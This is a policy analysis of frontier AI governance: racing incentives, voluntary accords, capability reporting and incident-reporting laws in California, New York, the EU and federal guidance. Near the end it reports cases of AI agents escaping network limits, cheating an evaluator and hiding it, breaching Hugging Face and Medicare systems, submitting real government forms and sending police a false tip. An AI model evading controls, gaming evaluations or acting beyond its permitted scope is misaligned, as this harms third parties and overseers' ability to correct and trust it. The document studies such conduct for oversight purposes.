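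Racing alone might be worth only 2, perhaps because the winner would suffer from an accident too. If the other company slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Slowing is better when *p* is more than one half. In this case, a believable pledge can change the outcome, because the companies will both slow down if they trust each other and both race if they don't.

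A law can change the outcome even when the payoff from racing alone is 4. If any company that races faces an expected fine of more than 1, the payoff from racing falls below 3 against a rival that slows and below 0 against a rival that races, so slowing is better in either case.

Outside verification can also help without a fine if the game repeats every month and each company will race once it discovers that the other is racing. A cheat gets 4 a month until its rival finds out and 1 a month afterwards, while companies that keep their word get 3. Suppose each company values next month's payoff at a fraction *δ* of this month's, and discovery takes *n* months. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

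3 ≥ 4(1 − *δ*ⁿ) + *δ*ⁿ

which simplifies to *δ*ⁿ ≥ 1/3. If *δ* is 0.9, the rival has to discover the cheating within ten months. If *δ* is 0.8, it has only four. The whole calculation fails if a few months of racing would give the cheat a lead that nobody could close.

Real developers don't know their exact payoffs, but the money already spent makes the payoff from racing alone look closer to 4 than to 2. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the 11 months to August 2026.

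### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed both verification and rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He considers current models good subjects for that research.

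Under his plan, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The limits on progress need government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

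*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected other executives' replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the plan, and his company also committed to the evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction and had already proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

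Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that every company already has the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, partly because it faces significant liability. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to developers, thought that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Both were in effect disputing the game's payoffs. If carelessness drives away customers and leads to lawsuits, a company may not gain from racing even when its rivals race. This argument is plausible for harm to customers, who can sue or leave, but much less convincing for a catastrophe, which could cost more than the company owns and fall mostly on people who were never its customers.

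Amodei has interests of his own, since a slowdown that every developer joined could help preserve Anthropic's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. These interests are a good reason for someone else to set the pace, but they don't show that the present pace is safe.

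The commitments that followed vary considerably in how easily outsiders can verify them. Altman said that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", which nobody can check because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. The promise of access for evaluators is much easier to verify, because outsiders can ask the evaluators whether they have their badges and laptops, and a company that expelled evaluators would attract attention.

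OpenAI had already shown that a developer can briefly stop training on its own. It halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the company also put off its stock-market listing until at least 2027 while continuing its safety work. A two-week halt is a far smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised, so it is weak evidence that either company would accept a long one.

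By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would add risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and broader control of the pace of AI development. He described Anthropic's own actions in this direction as first steps that it hoped to formalise over time, so outsiders can't yet hold the company to them.

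Amodei also argued that competition promotes safety. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. But competition was also Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause pledge, which suggests that less burdensome safety practices spread between rivals more easily than more burdensome ones.

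### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

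The accord covers training, so it applies to dangers that arise before release. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers limits the pace of development, which may explain why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign the accord two weeks after rejecting a slowdown.

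In December the companies made the accord more specific, agreeing to hire outside auditors by the 31st and setting January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors are therefore due before the standards they would most naturally apply. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor but may not learn what the auditor found, because the accord sends the findings to the company's board.

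Breaking the accord could still embarrass a company. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. The threat of a board or a law gives companies a reason to comply only while they believe it.

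More governments joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but its commitments are weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, but promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". A reluctant company could therefore decide that testing is not appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the call does little to reassure a developer that its main rivals will slow down.

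### What worked in nuclear power and aviation

Voluntary bodies have sometimes done much better. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and draws recommendations for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Its inspection teams include engineers from other companies' plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a poorly run plant has to face his peers. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

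The operators had strong reasons to care about one another's plants. An accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute to compensation if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, and the maximum contribution is more than $100 million per reactor. Most operators were regional monopolies, so they could show visiting engineers how a plant worked without helping a competitor take their customers.

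Peer pressure still needed the backing of a regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting adequate changes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report on its management, after which the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The sociologist Joseph Rees, who tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), regards the threat of government action as essential to INPO's influence.

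Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s. Its members studied past accidents, chose the measures likely to save the most lives and adopted many of them voluntarily. They aimed to cut the American fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years, and later reported that the risk of death had fallen by 83%. Better aircraft and some compulsory rules also contributed to that fall. The team could draw on decades of accident investigations to judge which measures would help.

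Frontier developers share some of these conditions. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents brought scrutiny on the whole industry, and Amodei urged every developer to act as though the incident had been its own. Peer inspection is also possible, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 by testing each other's released models. Musk has suggested that competitors review each new model for a week or two because they have an incentive to keep one another honest.

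But no law makes one developer pay for another's accident, and a rival who inspects an unreleased model may learn valuable secrets. The greatest difference is that no regulator can shut down an AI developer the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Hassabis chose as his template, does have a regulator behind it. Most American brokers who deal with the public must belong to the Authority, which can expel them and is supervised by the SEC. If membership in an AI standards body were voluntary, a developer could escape its requirements by leaving.

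### From company policy to law

The most lasting effect of self-governance has been to give legislators a model to copy. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. By the time California legislated in 2025, leading developers had been publishing frameworks for two years and could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that banking supervision followed the same path. It began by agreement among the banks, and statute later made it binding.

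SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and bars it from making materially false statements about doing so. The Attorney General can seek a fine if the developer breaks either rule. The developer can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was in force when Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, but it did not require the company to keep that commitment.

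Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European code of practice commit to more. They have to define in advance which systemic risks they would accept, and may continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria. Developers still write the first draft of their own limits, but they have to send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, which can question a weak limit and has the power to seek a fine.

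## Reporting capabilities to government

The frameworks that signatories to the European code send to the AI Office cover dangerous models in general. A capability report describes what one particular model can do, so that officials have time to act before that ability causes harm.

Suppose a developer finds during testing that a model can break into software that hospitals use. In a capability report, the developer would tell an agency this while the model was still inside the company, and the agency could get hospitals to fix the software. An incident report would arrive only after an agent had broken into a hospital or crossed some other limit. A model card, the public description that developers usually publish at release, has to leave out details that would help attackers, and those may be the ones the agency needs. A developer applying for a licence would have to wait for permission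 to release the model, but one that sends a capability report can carry on unless another law lets the agency stop it.

### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first American attempt to require such reports. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models", meaning models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order's interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

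Companies had to report their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected their training runs and the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST published guidance on testing, those results had to include any from tests of whether a model could help people obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

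The order's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information about industries that matter to national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Critics argued that Congress wrote the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software companies. The department could reply that it had long used the same power to survey defence suppliers.

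In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

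The government received some reports. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel developers to submit safety test results, and the bureau ran a pilot survey that year. But the Act restricts the publication of confidential business information, and the government did not release the answers or a list of the companies that gave them. No public record shows that a report led officials to delay a model or warn anyone. The order was in force for nearly 15 months but left almost no evidence about whether capability reports work.

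### What developers must report now

After the federal reporting duty ended, Bommasani and colleagues told California's governor in June 2025 that the AI industry still had no settled norms for transparency and that information was lacking in areas including pre-release testing. California enacted SB 53 that September.

The main capability report under California's frontier AI act is large developers' regular summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months by default, but a developer may set another reasonable schedule if it tells the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services in writing, according to the office's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The clause does not require the office to approve the schedule.

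Developers submit the internal-use summaries to the office through a confidential portal. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised information each year about critical safety incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen's overview, *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). SB 53 doesn't require the office to do the same for the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many the office received or how useful they were.

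Under the transparency chapter of the European code of practice, signatories fill in a standard form that records a model's architecture, size, training data, computing and energy use. They keep the form up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. For models with systemic risk, the safety chapter also requires a Model Report, in which the developer describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must send this report by the time it puts the model on the European market, although a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and finish within 15 business days.

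The European Model Report is far more detailed than a Californian summary, but it comes later. A developer that uses a model only internally does not have to submit one, though it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations.

The American government has meanwhile returned to voluntary arrangements. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an order under which companies may give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* likewise describes a request to share previews before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House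 finished the testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether companies did what the government had asked.

### From a test result to a decision

A report prevents harm only if the developer knows which ability to look for, tests for it and reports the result truthfully. The agency must then understand the report, have the power to act on it, and do so in time.

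Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole chain then succeeds 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If the agency has the power to act in only 10% of cases, the chain succeeds 5.9% of the time, and perfect testing would raise that only to 6.6%. Better reports therefore achieve little when a step after the report usually fails.

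A developer can't report an ability that nobody has discovered. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A year later, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave it tools and public descriptions of 15 known software flaws, and it exploited 13 of them (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, 2024). OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime, but even if it had reported honestly at release, it would have struggled to describe what GPT-4 could do with software that other people had not yet written. A duty to update reports helps. The European code has one, and SB 53 calls for written updates "as appropriate".

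A duty to summarise "any assessment" gives a developer a reason to assess less. SB 53 reduces this incentive by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, which must cover internal use, but they still choose the tests. Developers do sometimes announce results that are bad for business. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity while preparing to sell shares, and at first limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI deserves credit for this, although a "critical" rating also advertises how powerful the model is, and OpenAI both set and applied the threshold.

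American law requires chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they learn that a substance may pose a substantial risk. In 1981 DuPont found PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, in the blood of a pregnant worker's baby. The EPA learned of this two decades later from a lawyer who was suing the company. DuPont settled in 2005 for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in environmental projects, without admitting liability. Despite the reporting requirement, the EPA had no way of knowing that a report was missing. An AI agency wouldn't know either, unless a whistleblower or an auditor told it.

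The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. The expertise an agency needs to understand a report depends on the finding. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) gives two examples from cryptography. When an attack completely breaks a scheme within hours, anyone can run the code and see that it recovers the secret keys. When an attack only makes code-breaking somewhat faster, a computer-checked proof can help, but an expert may still have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. A state emergency office, which usually handles wildfires and earthquakes, would need outside help to assess the second kind of attack.

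SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to stop a release or a training run, even if the summary it receives is alarming. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, so the same information is more useful to it.

Under the 2024 proposal, a company that obtained an alarming result on 1 January would have had until 15 April to notify the bureau. If the bureau had sent questions that day, the answers would have been due on 15 May, four and a half months after the test. California's quarterly summaries are quicker, but Singer and colleagues warn that the state still has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. If AI did this, a developer's models could change a great deal between summaries.

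Officials must also keep what they receive secret. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, stored chemical plants' mandatory security reports. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the data, but it had to warn the plants that they might have. A file explaining how to get dangerous help from a frontier model would be at least as tempting to steal. If developers send only short summaries, a thief would learn less, but so would the agency. Developers that distrust an agency's security have a legitimate reason to send it as little as possible, and developers that don't want to report anyway will give the same reason.

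### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography secures bank transfers, messages and software updates with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

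They had told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use.

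The companies withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, one on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and one on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them exposed nobody. Anthropic appears to have judged well in handling the withheld and published attacks differently, but that was its own decision, and no capability-reporting law required it.

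In December, every step of the chain appears to have worked without a federal duty to report. The companies were looking for this ability and tested for it before release. The NSA is unusually well qualified to understand such a report. Officials did not need any power over the developers, because the remedy was for other people to change their encryption. When defenders can fix the problem, a report can be valuable even to an agency that cannot stop a release. This is much less true of biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to them cannot be fixed in a few months.

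Existing reporting duties would probably have done worse. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a mathematical weakness that researchers found with a model's help seems to fall outside it. A summary would have gone to an emergency office in California, possibly months later. The European Model Report wasn't yet due because the models were unreleased. The 2023 order came closest because it covered tests for finding software flaws, but the proposed rule called for quarterly reports.

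A rule written for such discoveries could work better. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. That December, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the American foundation that maintains it but had not promptly told the ministry.

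A deadline would also create a record that someone could check. The American companies say they reported "promptly", but they are withholding the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether that means a day or two months. There may be good security reasons for withholding the dates, but a rule could still require every developer to report them confidentially and let an inspector compare them with the test logs.

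Fast reporting matters because the remedy, migrating systems, is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Under Britain's timetable, the highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030. A reporting delay of a few weeks is short by comparison, but it matters if someone hostile finds the same weakness in that time, and two companies had already found weaknesses separately.

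A less willing developer could have kept the weakness secret to avoid awkward questions about the model, published it to impress investors, or sold it to a foreign intelligence service. It could also have released the model without running the cryptographic tests, leaving customers to discover the model's capabilities. Other laws might punish the sale, but none of the reporting duties described above would clearly have prevented the other choices. A mandatory rule would deter a developer from hiding a known result if it feared discovery, and another company's report of the same weakness might prompt officials to ask who else had known. The rule would not affect a developer that never ran the tests, unless it also required them. Nor would it bind developers abroad, and the joint statement notes that American companies are not the only ones doing this research.

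Telling the government first also assumes that the government will use the warning for defence. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. It reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that its tool might have been stolen. Unknown hackers published the tool in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted hospitals across England. The agency did warn network operators in December 2026, but a law that sends every such discovery to one intelligence agency would need another body, perhaps a civilian regulator or a congressional committee, to check how the agency uses it.

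### Bills to evaluate or block models

Three bills in Congress would go beyond reporting. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills has become law, and they would not override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would evaluate models | What the government could do |
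|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, limit how fast capabilities grow |

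The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bill for transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says that its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of varying state rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum and added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. Without binding standards, though, the regulator would have to argue case by case over what makes a model dangerous enough to block.

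Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. A developer can release a model even if an overworked agency never reads its capability report, but under the Act it would have to wait for the agency to process its licence application. This would give reluctant developers a strong reason to answer questions fully, but it would also delay harmless and useful models and give companies a reason to lobby whoever grants the licences. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, the "voluntary" review may already be harder to refuse than its name suggests. Because the licence would apply only to release, it would not cover months of internal use.

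The SAFE AI Act would cover that period, because evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. They would not have to rely on the developer's choice of tests or its account of the results. Jacobs also promises civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, routine evaluations would begin around July 2028.

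Evaluators working inside a company would have a fair chance of finding a cryptographic weakness that the company wanted to hide. They would need enough skill to recognise it, so they would have to be recruited from among people the developers also want to hire. Each evaluator would also be another person who knew the secret.

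## Which incidents must be reported, and when

A developer may have to file a capability report even when nothing has gone wrong. It has to file an incident report only when an event meets a legal definition, so the definition determines how much officials hear. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition covers any event that caused real-world harm, as well as near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The definitions in the American state laws are much narrower.

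### What the rules count as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. The text of SB 53 published by AGORA covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, with the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that limits whistleblowers' protection
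- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation meant to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased

Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed. California's legislators narrowed the definition of a reportable incident late in the bill's passage. A California Legislature analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm", and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the words "death or bodily injury" were added in the last changes.

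New York also dropped its original definition of a reportable incident. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes that version, which required developers to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the ...". In March 2026, before the act took effect, legislators replaced this with California's definition, which now appears in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

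The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an AI system's malfunction counts if it leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

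The Act sets no fixed deadline, but the code of practice does for its signatories. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. A shorter deadline for a breach than for a death makes sense if officials can still contain the breach. A signatory must report even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was responsible. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

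In October 2026, the American federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a broader definition in voluntary guidance for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. An action that an attacker tricked the agent into taking does not count. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The three reporting practices in the guidance are coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly.

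| Rules | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that one occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
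| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days for signatories | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Federal guidance | Control incident or near miss | No legal deadline | NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026, voluntary |

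All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. In that case, the developer must report it to a suitable authority, such as the police.

### The Hugging Face incident under each definition

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and communicated between test runs that were supposed to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts a website where developers share AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation.

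The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, devoted its first thematic brief to the incident on 21 September. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the panel called the incident an early warning of one way people could lose control of AI. The panel also concluded that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people could control more capable ones.

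California's SB 53 had been in force for months, so whether the incident had to be reported there depended entirely on the law's wording. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. The agents had clearly escaped their developer's control, but the loss-of-control clause requires "death or bodily injury". SB 53 also lists an unsupervised cyberattack as a route to catastrophe, but nothing suggests that this one caused close to $1 billion in damage.

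It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. The agents tried to hide their cheating, and a cybersecurity evaluation is meant to elicit hacking, not deception of the people running it. But the clause also requires the deception to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 gives no way to measure that. The UN panel's early warning seems like evidence of increased risk, so the state could reasonably have decided the other way.

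OpenAI did not have to report the incident to New York or Illinois, because neither state's law was yet in effect. If the same incident happened in 2027, it would probably not be reportable under either law, because both use the same definition as California, so the 72-hour deadline would not apply. New York's original definition would have fitted the incident much better, because the agents were acting on their own.

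OpenAI notified the European authorities, but experts disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Hennis (2026) is less sure in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act required a report.

It is unclear whether the European rules required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. The code sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach, including … cyberattacks", which describes the incident well. But the code gives precedence to the Act's definitions, and the Act's list of harms does not mention cyberattacks. OpenAI could therefore have argued that a break-in is reportable only if it also causes a listed harm, such as "serious harm to property".

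The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. OpenAI did not mean to test the agents on Hugging Face's live systems, but they ended up there. If the exclusion still applied at that point, it would leave out some of the incidents officials most need to know about.

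The European reporting duty already applied during the incident, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The Commission has since used its new powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute over OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews account, reports that the AI Office judged the documents both companies had volunteered to be insufficient and then sent them requests for information. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. California had concluded that SB 53's incident rules did not apply, so it could not have used them to follow up in this way.

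Because "serious" is vague, companies still have room to decide which incidents to report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not formally report a later incident known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company.

The answer is clearest under the federal definition. OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions without anyone telling them to, which would have counted as a control incident even if they had never reached Hugging Face. But the agencies published the definition three months too late for this case, and companies are still free to ignore it.

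### OpenAI asks for a wider law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants the law to apply to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. These would be actions that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

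The word "could" would make a large difference, because developers would no longer have to wait for an injury before reporting an incident. Extending the law to training would close another gap. A model partway through its first training run may not yet have passed SB 53's compute threshold, even if it can already break into other computers.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener thinks the state should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report unrequested model behaviour that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Even under this wording, OpenAI could still have argued about how much risk its agents had created.

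OpenAI's request also serves its own interests. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, pointed out that OpenAI may be able to absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than its competitors. OpenAI said that its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Legislators could limit the monitoring duty to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold, although a smaller company with a dangerous model would then escape it. Given OpenAI's motives, legislators should check who would pay for the change, but they should judge the proposed wording by which incidents it would catch.

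### Three smaller cases

During a test, an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and disclosed it publicly in October.

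Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and notified the police in early October.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

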